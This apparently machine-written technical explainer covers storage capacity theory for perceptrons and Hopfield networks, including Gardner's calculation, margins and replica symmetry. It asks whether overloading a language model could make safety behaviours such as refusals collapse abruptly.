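# Can storage capacity theory predict the abrupt collapse of learned behaviours under load?

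## What is storage capacity, and what would count as an abrupt collapse?

The storage capacity of a neural network is the largest number of items, relative to the network's size, that it can hold before errors become unavoidable. Since the 1980s, physicists have calculated it for simple, idealised networks, using methods they developed for magnets and other materials made of many interacting parts. One of these models, the Hopfield network, is famous for failing abruptly. Mehlig (2019) warns in *Machine learning with neural networks* that it may work well with a given number of memories, then fail to recognise anything after an attempt to store just one more.

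Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also neural networks with a finite number of adjustable parts. Some of the behaviours they learn are safety-relevant, meaning that losing them could cause harm. Examples include refusing a harmful request and asking before taking an irreversible action. Could overload make such a behaviour vanish as suddenly as the memories of a Hopfield network? Most of the terms needed to answer this question can be defined using a single artificial neuron.

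### One neuron, three messages

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes neural networks as simplified models of the brain, made of many units and weights that measure the strength of the connections between them. Training adjusts the weights. The simplest kind of neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

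Suppose such a neuron has two inputs, with weights w₁ and w₂, and must either pass (+1) or block (−1) each message. It should pass message A, with inputs (2, 1), and block message B, with inputs (1, −2). A message together with its required output is a *pattern*. The weights (1, 1) store both patterns, since A gives 2 + 1 = 3 and B gives 1 − 2 = −1. If the neuron must also block message C, with inputs (1, 3), no weights can store all three patterns. Passing A requires 2w₁ + w₂ to be positive, and blocking B requires −w₁ + 2w₂ to be positive. Their sum, w₁ + 3w₂, must then be positive, but blocking C requires it to be negative.

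The *load*, written α, is the number of patterns P divided by the size of the network N, which for this neuron is its number of weights. Here the load rose from 2/2 = 1 to 3/2 = 1.5. The *storage capacity*, α_c, is the largest load at which the network can still store every pattern. It depends on the network, the learning rule and the tolerance for errors. *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* (Lucibello and Malatesta, 2025) gives a capacity of about 0.83 random patterns per weight for a large neuron whose weights must each be +1 or −1, and 2 for one whose weights are freely adjustable. The capacity with two-valued weights could never exceed 1, because N such weights hold only N bits.

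The *margin*, κ, measures how safely the network stores a pattern. For the neuron, it is the distance between the message and the line that divides "pass" from "block". With weights (1, 1), message B lies only 0.71 from that line, so a disturbance of that size in its inputs could flip the answer. With weights (1, 3), both A and B lie 1.58 away. Both settings give the same outputs, so a test that only counts right answers would score them equally. A language model picks the next token (a word or part of one) by giving every candidate a score. Its margin is the right candidate's score minus the highest score among the other candidates.

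The *overlap*, m, is another useful measure for networks that recall a whole stored pattern. It is the share of units that match the pattern minus the share that don't. If 95 of 100 units match, m is 0.9. Perfect recall gives an m of 1, and chance, with half the units matching, gives 0.

### Jumps and steep slopes

Had message C carried the opposite label, the neuron could have stored it. A small network therefore has no single breaking point, only odds. Mehlig gives them exactly for a neuron of this type, for inputs without special alignments and labels assigned by coin toss. The chance that P patterns fit into N weights is 1 as long as P is no larger than N. Beyond that it is (1/2)^(P−1) times the sum of the binomial coefficients C(P−1, k) for k from 0 to N−1. For three patterns and two weights this comes to 3/4. At P = 2N it is always 1/2, whatever the size. On either side of that point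 size matters a great deal, as the formula shows when worked out for three neurons:

| Number of weights | Chance at load 1.8 | Chance at load 2.0 | Chance at load 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 50% | about 0.001% |

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) gives a version of the formula for large networks that depends on the square root of the number of weights, so a neuron with a hundred times as many weights has an uncertain zone about ten times narrower. The curve becomes a true step only for an infinitely large neuron.

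Physicists call such a step a phase transition and describe it with an *order parameter*, a measured quantity that indicates which of two regimes a system is in. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) divides transitions into two kinds. In a *discontinuous* (or first-order) transition, the order parameter jumps. When ice melts at 0 °C, for example, the density jumps from that of ice to that of water. In a *continuous* transition, the order parameter changes without a jump, though its slope may change abruptly. As an iron magnet heats up, for example, its magnetisation shrinks to zero at a critical temperature and stays at zero above it.

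A continuous transition can still be steep. In the simplest theory of a magnet, about half of the full magnetisation remains at nine tenths of the critical temperature, and all of it disappears over the last tenth. So it helps to have separate terms for what a user of a system would notice. An *abrupt collapse* is a large loss of a behaviour over a small increase in load. *Graceful degradation* is a loss that grows in step with the load. A discontinuous transition in a large network produces an abrupt collapse, but an abrupt collapse can also come from a continuous transition with a steep curve, or happen without any transition.

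Strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition of either kind. Kadanoff argues that the quantities in question derive from a sum with one smooth term for each possible configuration of the system. A finite sum of smooth terms is smooth, so only an infinite sum can have a break. As a simulated magnet grows, though, its curve steepens until it looks like a jump to a casual observer.

Physicists calculate with infinite networks mostly because the mathematics becomes manageable. They let P and N grow together while holding their ratio fixed. Chance differences between sets of random patterns then average out, and a few order parameters can replace a sum over all possible weight settings, of which there are 2^N in Lucibello and Malatesta's case. In any real network, however, the theory's jump corresponds to a slope, whose steepness has to be found by calculation or experiment.

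### Ways of loading a model

For a single neuron, P and N are simple counts. An experimenter can increase the load on a language model in several ways, which may not all push it toward the same limit.

Training more items into a fixed number of weights matches the theory most closely. In *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs*, Stepanyants, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply the load P/N to a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. P becomes the length of a memorised text and N the number of units in the layer that the adapter changes. Other papers measure the limit directly. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), adapters of fixed size saturated as they were trained on more and more knowledge, and those of higher rank (roughly, wider ones) saturated later. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) estimates a lower bound of 2.0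 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. At two bits per parameter, an adapter with 40 million parameters, a usual size for a model of 7 billion, would hold ten megabytes.

These counts assume that each item is arbitrary, like a telephone number. If a rule connects the items, more of them can help the network learn it. Lucibello and Malatesta also treat a neuron with two-valued weights that learns from the answers of another such neuron. Past about 1.25 examples per weight, its error on new inputs drops discontinuously to zero, because the examples are enough to determine the rule. "Refuse harmful requests" is partly a rule and partly a long list of cases, so a thousand more examples of refusal need not add a thousand units of load.

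A second way to increase the load is to shrink the network while keeping the items the same. Engineers compress models by deleting weights or by storing each one with fewer bits. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports tests on 14 models and measures the damage in nats, a unit of prediction error. One extra nat means that the model gives the right next word, on average, a little over a third of its former probability. At four bits per weight, the error rose by a few tenths of a nat in large models and by one to two nats in small ones. At three bits, 12 of the 14 models collapsed, with error rising by 4.6 to 28 nats. Removing one bit is a small step, but it halves the number of values a weight can take. Rounding also disturbs every weight at once, so the collapse could mean that the margins were too small to withstand the disturbance, rather than that the model had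 run out of storage capacity.

An experimenter can also increase the load by adding demands to a single prompt, without changing the weights. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model, lists of rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. The load is the number of rules, and he defines capacity as the number the model can hold at a chosen success rate. He found a capacity of about 37 or 38 rules at 95 per cent. This capacity is a limit on what the model can handle at one time, and there is no agreed N to divide it by. The theory behind the neuron's capacity does not automatically apply to it.

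Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, adds items to store, but it also moves the existing weights in a new direction, and that alone may undo an old behaviour while the model still has plenty of room. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) studied three 7-billion-parameter models under preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It varied β, a setting that controls how tightly the training ties the model to its starting point. Behaviour was most sensitive near one value of β in all three models, and some of the losses persisted after β was changed back. The set-up did not require the models to be full.

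### The worry and its rival

The safety worry is that a model can keep giving the right outputs while its margin shrinks. Each added pattern puts another condition on the weights, which can reduce the best available margin but never increase it. Every pattern still gets the right output up to the capacity limit. If refusals share their weights, and therefore that limit, with everything else a model has learned, a developer who tests refusals at moderate load could see a perfect score shortly before they fail. The developer might then compress the model, or a customer might fill its prompt with instructions, without anyone repeating the tests, because the first results showed no problem.

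The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that average performance improves smoothly with scale and training while performance on individual tasks can change sharply, which makes a model's abilities harder to forecast. This is only indirect support for abrupt collapse, because the review deals mostly with abilities that appear as models grow, and these need not disappear in the same way under load. The review also uses "phase transition" loosely, without assuming a discontinuity.

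Many researchers would expect large trained networks to lose performance gradually instead, with some reason. The patterns in the classical calculations are statistically alike, so they all fail at about the same load, but real items differ. A model has encountered some requests thousands of times and others once, so their margins differ, and if each fails at its own load, overall performance declines gradually. Training also spreads errors out. For example, a neuron faced with three messages can still get two of them right. Kutomanov's survey of earlier work includes a test of 20 models with 10 to 500 simultaneous instructions, in which some models declined steadily from the start while others stayed almost flawless up to a critical number of instructions and then quickly got worse.

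Three claims run together in this debate, and evidence for one often passes for evidence for another.

- *The limit claim:* a model of a given size can hold, or handle, only so much.
- *The jump claim:* when the load passes that limit, a behaviour collapses abruptly.
- *The forecast claim:* somebody could know in advance at what load the collapse will come.

The limit claim is the easiest to support, and the adapter measurements already support it for memorised material. It does not imply the jump claim. The table above shows that the chance of storing *every* pattern falls more sharply at the limit as the neuron grows, but a neuron just past its limit may have to lose only one pattern. A Hopfield network loses all of its patterns at the corresponding point, so the jump depends on how a network stores and recalls patterns and has to be shown for each kind of network.

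The forecast claim also requires knowing P, N and the statistics of the patterns. Theorists know all three for a neuron with random patterns, so they can calculate α_c on paper. For a deployed language model, N is sometimes published, but nobody has counted how many patterns a habit of refusing amounts to, or how many other things the same weights already store.

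## Why does the Hopfield network lose all its memories at once?

In 1982, John Hopfield described his network as a memory that recovers a whole pattern from a damaged copy. The network has N units, each with a value of +1 or −1, and a pattern assigns one of these values to every unit. For example, a pattern could be a black-and-white picture with one unit per pixel. Each pair of units shares a weight, which pushes them toward the same value if it is positive and toward opposite values if it is negative.

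The weights come from the Hebb rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. For each pattern, the rule adds 1/N to the weight between two units that have the same value in that pattern, and subtracts 1/N if their values differ. As a formula, the weight between units i and j is

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) × the sum of ξᵢξⱼ over all P patterns,

where ξᵢ is the value of unit i in a pattern. Sompolinsky (1988), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks*, points out that a network can learn a new pattern this way in a single session, without refreshing the old ones. But the rule also has no means of turning a pattern away or removing one. The 500th pattern goes into the weights at the same strength as the first.

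To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy of it. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the sum as its new value, and the units repeat this until none of them changes. They eventually stop because the weights between any two units are the same in both directions, so every change lowers a quantity called the energy. The network has recalled the pattern if it stops at or very near that pattern. Unlike the single neuron that passes or blocks messages, this network uses its output as its next input.

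### Noise from the other patterns

Suppose the network is exactly in one of its stored patterns. The weights that this pattern contributed push each unit toward its correct value with a strength of almost exactly 1. The other patterns add crosstalk to each unit's input, a sum of (P − 1)(N − 1) terms that are each +1/N or −1/N at random. Each term has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/N², so the sum has a variance of about P/N, which is the load α. Kleinfeld (2005) goes through the steps in *Storage Capacity in Associative Networks for (Near) Perfect Recall*. Because the crosstalk is a sum of so many small random terms, it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √α.

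A unit flips to the wrong value only if the crosstalk opposes the signal and is larger than 1. This has probability Φ(−1/√α), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Kleinfeld's formula gives twice this probability because it also counts large crosstalk that agrees with the signal, which can't flip the unit. With 1,000 units and 100 patterns, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.32, so it must oppose the signal by more than about 3.2 standard deviations to flip a unit. On average, fewer than one of the 1,000 units flips.

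A large network of N units recalls its patterns without any errors only while the number of patterns, P, is below N/(2 ln N), which is 72 patterns for 1,000 units. Just past this limit, a few units are wrong but the pattern is still easy to recognise, so memory does not collapse there.

### Where the network comes to rest

The crosstalk formula covers only the first round of updating. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated where the network ends up. They used the replica method, a technique for averaging over random stored patterns by treating several copies of the same network at once, and they assumed that all the copies are interchangeable (replica symmetry). For a very large network with no randomness in its updating, the overlap m between the resting state and the stored pattern follows from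 two equations:

m = erf(y)

y(√(2α) + (2/√π) exp(−y²)) = erf(y)

Here erf is the error function, a rescaled bell-curve probability that rises from 0 at y = 0 toward 1. The variable y measures the strength of the signal against the crosstalk once the network has settled. The lecture notes *Associative Memory and the Hopfield Model* reach the same equations without replicas, by following signal and crosstalk until they are consistent with each other, and then solve for the load:

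α = ½ [erf(y)/y − (2/√π) exp(−y²)]²

As y increases from zero, the right-hand side rises from zero to a peak of 0.138 at y ≈ 1.51, then falls. Any load below the peak therefore has two solutions. At a load of 0.10, they are m ≈ 0.86 and m ≈ 0.998. Only the larger is stable, so the network settles at that value, with 0.1% of its units wrong. As the load grows, the two solutions move closer together. They meet at a load of 0.138, where m is 0.967, and at higher loads neither exists.

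The share of wrong units is (1 − m)/2, so just before the collapse it is only 1.6 per cent (Amit and colleagues give 1.5). As more patterns are added, the equations have no stable state at overlaps such as 0.9 or 0.8, so the overlap falls straight to m = 0, which is chance. The stored patterns are random and were stored at equal strength, so they all reach this point at the same load.

### One more wrong unit

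The two formulas can be worked out side by side:

| Load α | Units wrong after one round | Units wrong at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| 0.10 | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| 0.12 | 0.19% | 0.34% |
| 0.13 | 0.28% | 0.64% |
| 0.138 | 0.36% | 1.6% |
| 0.15 | 0.49% | pattern lost |

In a network of 1,000 units storing 138 patterns, the first round of updating flips three or four units of a stored pattern. With 150 patterns, it flips about five. This small increase gives no sign of a collapse, but in the theory the network keeps the pattern when it stores 138 and loses it when it stores 150.

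The difference arises in the later rounds because the units that flip are not a random sample. Crosstalk from other patterns flips them, so each flip brings the network slightly closer to those patterns and strengthens their crosstalk in the next round. Amit and colleagues measure this amplification with a quantity r, where the variance of the crosstalk is α at the start and αr at rest. At the limit, r is about 1.49. Most of the damage comes from this extra noise, since the errors have raised the variance of the crosstalk by about half but cut the signal by only 3 per cent.

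We can check this by removing the amplification. With r fixed at 1, the equation becomes m = erf(m/√(2α)). At a load of 0.15 it gives about 0.5 per cent of units wrong, almost the same as after one round. As the load rises further, the overlap declines without any jump and reaches zero only at 2/π, about 0.64. *Efficiency of Local Learning Rules in Threshold-Linear Associative Networks* (Schönsberg, Roudi and Treves, 2022) describes highly diluted networks that behave like this. Each unit has inputs from only a small share of the others, and the load is the number of patterns per input. Two units therefore rarely influence each other in both directions, and the error rises smoothly to 50 per cent. So overloading with the Hebb rule does not by itself produce an abrupt collapse.

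Sparse wiring does not guarantee that memories are lost gradually, however. In highly diluted networks whose units have graded outputs instead of two values, the transition is usually discontinuous, although Schönsberg and colleagues add that the overlap lost can be small. Sompolinsky attributes the catastrophic loss in Hopfield's network to its strong nonlinearity and abundant feedback, and the graded case suggests that the shape of the units' response can matter as much as the wiring. The network loses all its memories at once because the Hebb rule gives no pattern an advantage over the rest.

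### How firm is the figure of 0.138?

Amit and colleagues knew that their solution was flawed, because at zero temperature (no randomness in the updating) its entropy is slightly negative, which is impossible for units with two values. This means that the copies are not really interchangeable. The correction, called replica symmetry breaking, sorts them into groups, and groups within groups, in as many steps as the calculation needs. A one-step calculation in 1986 raised the predicted limit to 0.144, which agreed well with simulations, and for some years this seemed to settle the matter.

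Steffan and Kühn (1994) repeated the calculation in *Replica symmetry breaking in attractor neural network models* and found a capacity of 0.138186 with one step of replica symmetry breaking and 0.138187 with two, compared with 0.137906 with none. The earlier team had searched for the solution with a randomised numerical method, while Steffan and Kühn derived the equations and solved them. A third researcher confirmed their values with separate software. The correction also barely changes the overlap at the limit, from 0.9674 to 0.9668, so the jump stays almost the same size.

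Earlier simulations had put the limit near 0.145. Stiefvater, Müller and Kühn (1996), in *Averaging and finite-size analysis for disorder*, argued that those studies had extrapolated to infinite size in questionable ways, partly by averaging a quantity that a few unusual sets of patterns can dominate. Their simulations, with up to 5,120 units, gave 0.141 ± 0.0015, which is closer to the theoretical value but still doesn't match it exactly.

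The same runs, all on finite networks, each started from an exact copy of a stored pattern, and nearly all ended with an overlap close to 0.95 or close to 0.3. Near the limit, a network may keep some patterns and lose others, but it rarely keeps one partly intact. As the network grows, the runs gather near 0.95 below the limit and near 0.3 above it. Stiefvater and colleagues expect the share ending near the wrong value to shrink exponentially with size, so the gradual decline should become an abrupt drop quite quickly.

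An overlap of 0.3 means that 65 per cent of the units are right, which is better than chance, but the theory predicts an overlap of zero. In *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987), Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky report the same leftover overlap and judge it too low for meaningful recall. Their 1985 paper suggests a possible cause. Above the limit, there can still be states that no change to a single unit would improve, and a network moving away from the pattern can get stuck in one. A little randomness in the updating would soon free it.

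In the 1985 calculation, the recalled patterns are the states of lowest energy only below a load of about 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.138, disordered states that resemble none of the patterns have lower energy, but recall still works because an energy barrier, which grows with the size of the network, keeps the network from reaching them. Supercooled water stays liquid below 0 °C for a similar reason. Recall therefore shows no noticeable change at 0.05. It collapses at about 0.138, when the states that correspond to the patterns disappear.

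### Networks that forget

The Hebb rule keeps every pattern at full strength, so an obvious remedy is to let old ones fade, as several physicists proposed in 1986. In *Solvable models of working memories*, Mézard, Nadal and Toulouse (1986) analysed a scheme that Nadal, Toulouse and two colleagues had proposed the same year. Each time the network stores a new pattern, the scheme shrinks all existing weights by a small factor to keep their overall size constant, so older patterns lose strength exponentially. In a network of 1,000 units at a typical setting, a pattern still has 62 per cent of its original strength after the network has stored 60 more.

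Such a network can keep learning new patterns indefinitely. Starting from blank, it recalls everything until the load reaches 0.067 patterns per unit. After that it recalls only the most recent patterns, about 0.06 per unit in simulations, however many it has learned in total. This is less than half of Hopfield's 0.138, and Mézard and colleagues show that some loss of capacity is unavoidable, because capacity is highest when all patterns are stored with equal strength. If each new pattern is stored too weakly, interference from the remains of older ones prevents the network from recalling any pattern.

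Individual patterns are still lost abruptly. The oldest pattern that the network can recall has an overlap of about 0.97, and once a pattern passes its limit, the retrieval solution vanishes, just as in Hopfield's network. But the patterns reach their limits one at a time, so the share of all patterns recalled declines gradually. The network never loses a pattern that it relearns often enough.

Giorgio Parisi proposed a different scheme, in which no weight may exceed a fixed maximum. *Forgetting Memories and Their Attractiveness* (2019) reports simulations of this scheme in which the range of damaged copies from which the network can recover a pattern shrinks exponentially with the pattern's age. An old memory may therefore pass a test that starts from a perfect copy but fail one that starts from a slightly damaged copy.

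### Sparse patterns and steeper energies

Other changes to the design move the limit without removing the jump. In Hopfield's random patterns half of the units are active (+1), far more than in the brain's cortex. Steffan and Kühn also calculated the limit for patterns with one unit in ten active, which require some adjustment to the learning rule and the units' threshold. The limit rises to between 0.48 and 0.50 in theory, and to about 0.585 in simulations. But a sparse pattern contains less information, 0.47 bits per unit instead of 1, so the theoretical gain in bits is about 70 per cent. At the limit the overlap is still about 0.83, and then the solution vanishes as before.

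A more radical change is to make the energy steeper. In Hopfield's network, each stored pattern lowers the energy in proportion to the square of its overlap with the current state. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with higher powers and called the result dense associative memory. With power n, a pattern pushes on each unit in proportion to its overlap raised to the power n − 1. In a network of 1,000 units, an unrelated pattern typically has an overlap of about 0.03 by chance. It pushes about a thirtieth as hard as the pattern being recalled when n = 2, but only about a thirty-thousandth as hard when n = 4, so the network can store far more patterns before crosstalk disrupts recall.

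When each weight joins n units instead of two, the number of patterns a network of N units can hold grows as N^(n−1), according to Mishima, Sakata and Mimura (2026) in *Sequential Retrieval in Dense Associative Memory*. For n = 4, that is the cube of the number of units. But the number of weights grows as Nⁿ, so the capacity in bits per weight does not grow with the size of the network. Mishima and colleagues also note that a version with continuous values has the same update rule as attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different parts of its text.

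The paper itself studies a network that recalls patterns in sequence. Each pattern pushes the units toward the next one, so the network keeps moving instead of coming to rest. For n of 3 or more, the variance of the crosstalk depends only on n and the load, so errors no longer amplify the noise. Recall still collapses abruptly, unlike the smooth decline seen in highly diluted networks, because the signal now depends on a power of the overlap. For n = 3, the overlap after each round is erf(m²/s), where m is the overlap before it and s increases with the load. A small loss of overlap reduces the signal by about twice as much, which lowers the overlap further in the next round, and no steady recall is possible with an overlap below about 0.84. Raising n also increases the capacity for sequences less than the growth with N suggests, since the coefficient of N^(n−1) falls steadily as n increases.

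### Patterns that are stored but unstable

In all these networks, feedback during recall decides whether a stored pattern is of any use. Cohen and Lengyel (2025), in *Dynamical stability for dense patterns in attractor neural networks*, separate the two questions of whether a pattern is stored and whether the network can return to it. Their units have graded outputs, like the firing rates of nerve cells, and the Hebb rule plays no part. An optimiser instead looks for the smallest weights that leave every pattern exactly unchanged by updating. It can find them for up to one pattern per unit, provided that no unit is ever completely silent. (For two-valued units, the best possible weights reach 2, some 14 times Hopfield's limit.)

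A pattern that updating leaves unchanged can still be unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. Cohen and Lengyel therefore asked whether a tiny disturbance dies away or grows. They found a second critical load, below the capacity, and practically all the patterns go from stable to unstable as the load rises past it. This critical load depends on how unevenly activity is spread over the units and on how each unit responds to its input. Simulations with 512 units show the same switch.

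The patterns switch together because their stability depends on averages over the whole set of weights, and these averages are nearly the same for every pattern. All-or-nothing failure therefore doesn't require a crude learning rule. Between the two critical loads, every pattern would pass a test that starts the network exactly in that pattern and checks that it stays there, but the network could not recover any of them from a damaged copy.

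## What does Gardner's calculation say about loads at and beyond capacity?

The limit of 0.138 applies to the Hebb rule, which is one way of choosing weights. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner asked whether any choice of weights could store a given set of patterns, regardless of the learning rule. For random patterns, she found a capacity of 2 patterns per unit. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, call this a major breakthrough, since it sets a limit that no learning rule can exceed.

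The new question also makes the problem smaller. A Hopfield-type network keeps a pattern unchanged if every unit outputs its correct value given the values of the others. If the weight from one unit to another may differ from the weight in the opposite direction, each unit has its own N incoming weights, which can be chosen independently of the other units' weights. We can therefore study a single neuron with N weights and P patterns. At a load of 2, Hebb weights give such a neuron the wrong output for 24 per cent of its patterns. Gardner's result means that, up to this load, other weights exist that give the correct output for every pattern.

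### The volume of solutions

Gardner took random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a coin toss decide each required output y. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no output, so she fixed their overall size by making their squares add up to N. Each allowed setting is then a point on a sphere in N dimensions, and physicists call the neuron a spherical perceptron. A setting stores a pattern with margin κ if

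y(w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂ + … + w_Nξ_N)/√N ≥ κ.

Because the size of the weights is fixed, the left-hand side is the pattern's distance from the boundary between the two outputs, with a minus sign if the pattern is on the wrong side.

Each pattern rules out exactly half of the sphere when κ = 0, and more when κ is larger. The Gardner volume, V, is the share of the sphere that none of the P patterns rules out. Lucibello and Malatesta point out that for the spherical perceptron this remaining region is convex, because it is an overlap of half-spheres. It is therefore a single piece, and the shortest path between two solutions stays inside it.

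### From the volume to the capacity

V depends on which patterns happen to be drawn, and its average can be far from its typical value. With κ = 0, any given weights satisfy a random pattern with probability one half, so the average of V is exactly 2^(−P). This is above zero at every load, so it cannot be used to find the capacity. The average is dominated by a few lucky sets of patterns that leave unusually large volumes. Suppose each new pattern left either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the remaining volume, with equal chances. After 100 patterns the average volume would be 0.5¹⁰⁰, but the typical volume would be 0.3¹⁰⁰, smaller by a factor of about 10²². Gardner therefore calculated the average of ln V, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the average of a long sum is also its typical value.

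Averaging a logarithm directly is hard. The replica method replaces it with averages of powers, using the identity

⟨ln V⟩ = limit of (⟨Vⁿ⟩ − 1)/n as n → 0,

where the angle brackets mean an average over random patterns. For a whole number n, Vⁿ has a concrete meaning. It is the chance that n copies of the neuron, each with its own randomly drawn weights, all store the same P patterns. Physicists work out a formula for whole n and then let n shrink to zero in it, a step that the mathematics does not justify in general.

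The next step is to average over the patterns. A random pattern gives each copy a certain distance from its boundary. In a large neuron these n distances follow a joint bell curve, and the correlation between copies a and b is the overlap of their weights:

q_ab = (w₁ᵃw₁ᵇ + w₂ᵃw₂ᵇ + … + w_Nᵃw_Nᵇ)/N.

The individual patterns thus drop out of the calculation, and only the overlaps remain. (The overlap m of the Hopfield network compares its state with a pattern, whereas q compares two sets of weights.) Gardner assumed replica symmetry, so every pair of copies has the same overlap q. In a large neuron one value of q dominates, and as n goes to zero the calculation gives

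⟨ln V⟩/N = ½[ln(1 − q) + q/(1 − q)] + α ∫ Dt ln H((κ + √q t)/√(1 − q)).

Here ∫ Dt is an average over t, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and H(x) is the probability that a draw from that distribution exceeds x. The correct q is the value at which the expression's derivative with respect to q is zero. The first term measures how much of the sphere is available to solutions with overlap q, and the second measures how likely such solutions are to satisfy the patterns.

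With no patterns, q is 0, because two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost at right angles. Each new pattern shrinks the region of solutions and raises q. Krauth and Mézard note that at a load of 0.85 the region's volume has fallen to about 2^(−N), and two typical solutions have an overlap q of about 0.5. At capacity the region shrinks to a point and q reaches 1.

Near q = 1, the first term grows as 1/(2(1 − q)). The second falls as the same quantity multiplied by −α and by the integral of (t + κ)² over the part of the bell curve above −κ. The two can balance there only at one load:

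α_c(κ) = 1 / ∫_{−κ}^{∞} Dt (t + κ)².

*Beyond storage capacity in a single model neuron* (Györgyi and Reimann, 2000) gives the same formula with the sign of t reversed. For κ = 0, the integral is half the variance of a symmetric distribution with variance 1, so it equals ½ and the capacity is 2.

The formula can be read as a limit on how far the weights can move the patterns. Each pattern starts at a random distance from the boundary, drawn from a bell curve. If that distance is below κ, the weights have to raise it to κ. With N weights, the squares of these increases can add up to at most N. At κ = 0, half of the patterns need an increase, and the average squared increase over all patterns is ½, so the neuron reaches the limit at 2N patterns.

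For margins of zero or more, Gardner's result has been proved without the replica method. Chen and Mourrat (2026), in *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models*, credit the 2003 proof to Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi.

### Cover's count

Gong and Li (2026) note in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* that the information theorist Thomas Cover had reached the figure of 2 in 1965 by counting regions. Each pattern corresponds to a plane through the centre of the sphere of weights. Settings on one side of the plane output +1 for that pattern, and settings on the other side output −1. P planes cut the sphere into regions. All the settings in a region give the same outputs for all P patterns, so each region corresponds to one labelling that the neuron can produce. The chance that the neuron can fit labels chosen by coin toss is therefore the number of regions divided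 by 2^P, the number of possible labellings.

With two weights the sphere is a circle. Three lines through its centre make six regions, and three patterns have eight possible labellings, which explains the chance of 3/4 for the neuron with three messages. In higher dimensions, a new plane splits in two every region it crosses. The number of regions it crosses equals the number of pieces into which the older planes divide the new one, which has one dimension fewer. If R(P, N) is the number of regions, then

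R(P + 1, N) = R(P, N) + R(P, N − 1).

Dividing the solution by 2^P gives Mehlig's formula for a neuron's chance of success, which is one half at P = 2N.

Cover's argument doesn't use the replica method, and it holds for neurons with few inputs as well as infinitely many. But it only considers whether the outputs are right. Gardner's calculation also gives the margin by which the neuron can get them right, which matters more for whether a collapse has warning signs.

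### How the margin runs out

Inverting α_c(κ) gives the largest margin achievable at each load. To show how well a given margin protects against errors, we can add random noise one fifth as large as the typical input to every input. The effect depends on how far all the patterns are from the boundary, and the theory also gives the distribution of these distances. When the weights maximise the margin, a share 1 − H(κ) of the patterns lies exactly at the margin, and the distances of the rest follow the part of the bell curve above κ.

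| Load α | Best margin κ | Wrong outputs without noise | Wrong outputs with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0% | under 0.001% |
| 1.0 | 0.47 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 0% | 11% |
| 1.9 | 0.03 | 0% | 25% |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0% | 28% |

A test on the exact training patterns gives a perfect score up to capacity, even though most of the robustness is lost continuously between loads of 1 and 1.9. Near capacity, the margin falls almost linearly, by about 0.03 for every 0.1 of added load. A test on noisy versions of the patterns would detect the decline long before capacity, and even two or three loads would be enough to show its direction.

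These margins are also the largest possible. A training method that stops as soon as all outputs are right usually leaves some patterns much closer to the boundary. A recurrent network trained this way is somewhat worse at repairing damaged patterns because, as Krauth and Mézard note, a larger margin lets the network recover a pattern from a wider range of damaged copies.

### Errors beyond the limit

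Past a load of 2, no setting gets everything right, and the natural question becomes how few errors the best setting makes. Gardner and Bernard Derrida worked this out in 1988, again assuming replica symmetry. In terms of the budget, the best weights simply abandon the patterns that would be most expensive to lift. For κ = 0, one first finds the largest lift x that the neuron can still afford, from

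α ∫₀ˣ Dt t² = 1.

The share of errors is then H(x). Just above a load of 2, x is very large and the share of errors is close to zero, so there is no jump.

The table compares this with a cruder method, which stores 2N of the patterns perfectly and leaves the rest to chance.

| Load α | Errors with the best weights | Errors if the rest are left to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 2.5 | 1.6% | 10% |
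| 3.0 | 3.3% | 17% |
| 4.0 | 6.2% | 25% |

The best weights do so much better because the adjustment needed to store the patterns is concentrated in a few of them. At a load of 2.1, the total adjustment needed is 5 per cent above the neuron's limit, and leaving out the 0.24 per cent of patterns that need the most is enough to bring it within the limit.

The abrupt change at the limit is therefore in whether a perfect solution exists. A neuron with 1,000 weights can almost always store 1,800 random patterns without error, and almost never 2,200. Yet at 2,200 patterns the best weights get only about a dozen wrong, and weights that give 99 per cent correct outputs exist up to a load of about 2.3 patterns per weight. *Spherical perceptron as a storage memory with limited errors*, a 2013 paper, treats the limit for a given permitted error rate as a storage capacity in its own right.

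The single neuron also has none of the feedback that destroys recall in a Hopfield network, so its errors have no way of multiplying.

The percentages in the table are slightly too low, because replica symmetry fails beyond capacity. Györgyi and Reimann explain that no finite number of symmetry-breaking steps fully corrects this. They worked out one case in full, with a required margin of 1 and a load of 1, which is far above the capacity of 0.52 for that margin. If every pattern with a margin below 1 counts as an error, even when its output is right, the smallest error share is 0.136 under the full theory and 0.131 under the replica-symmetric formula.

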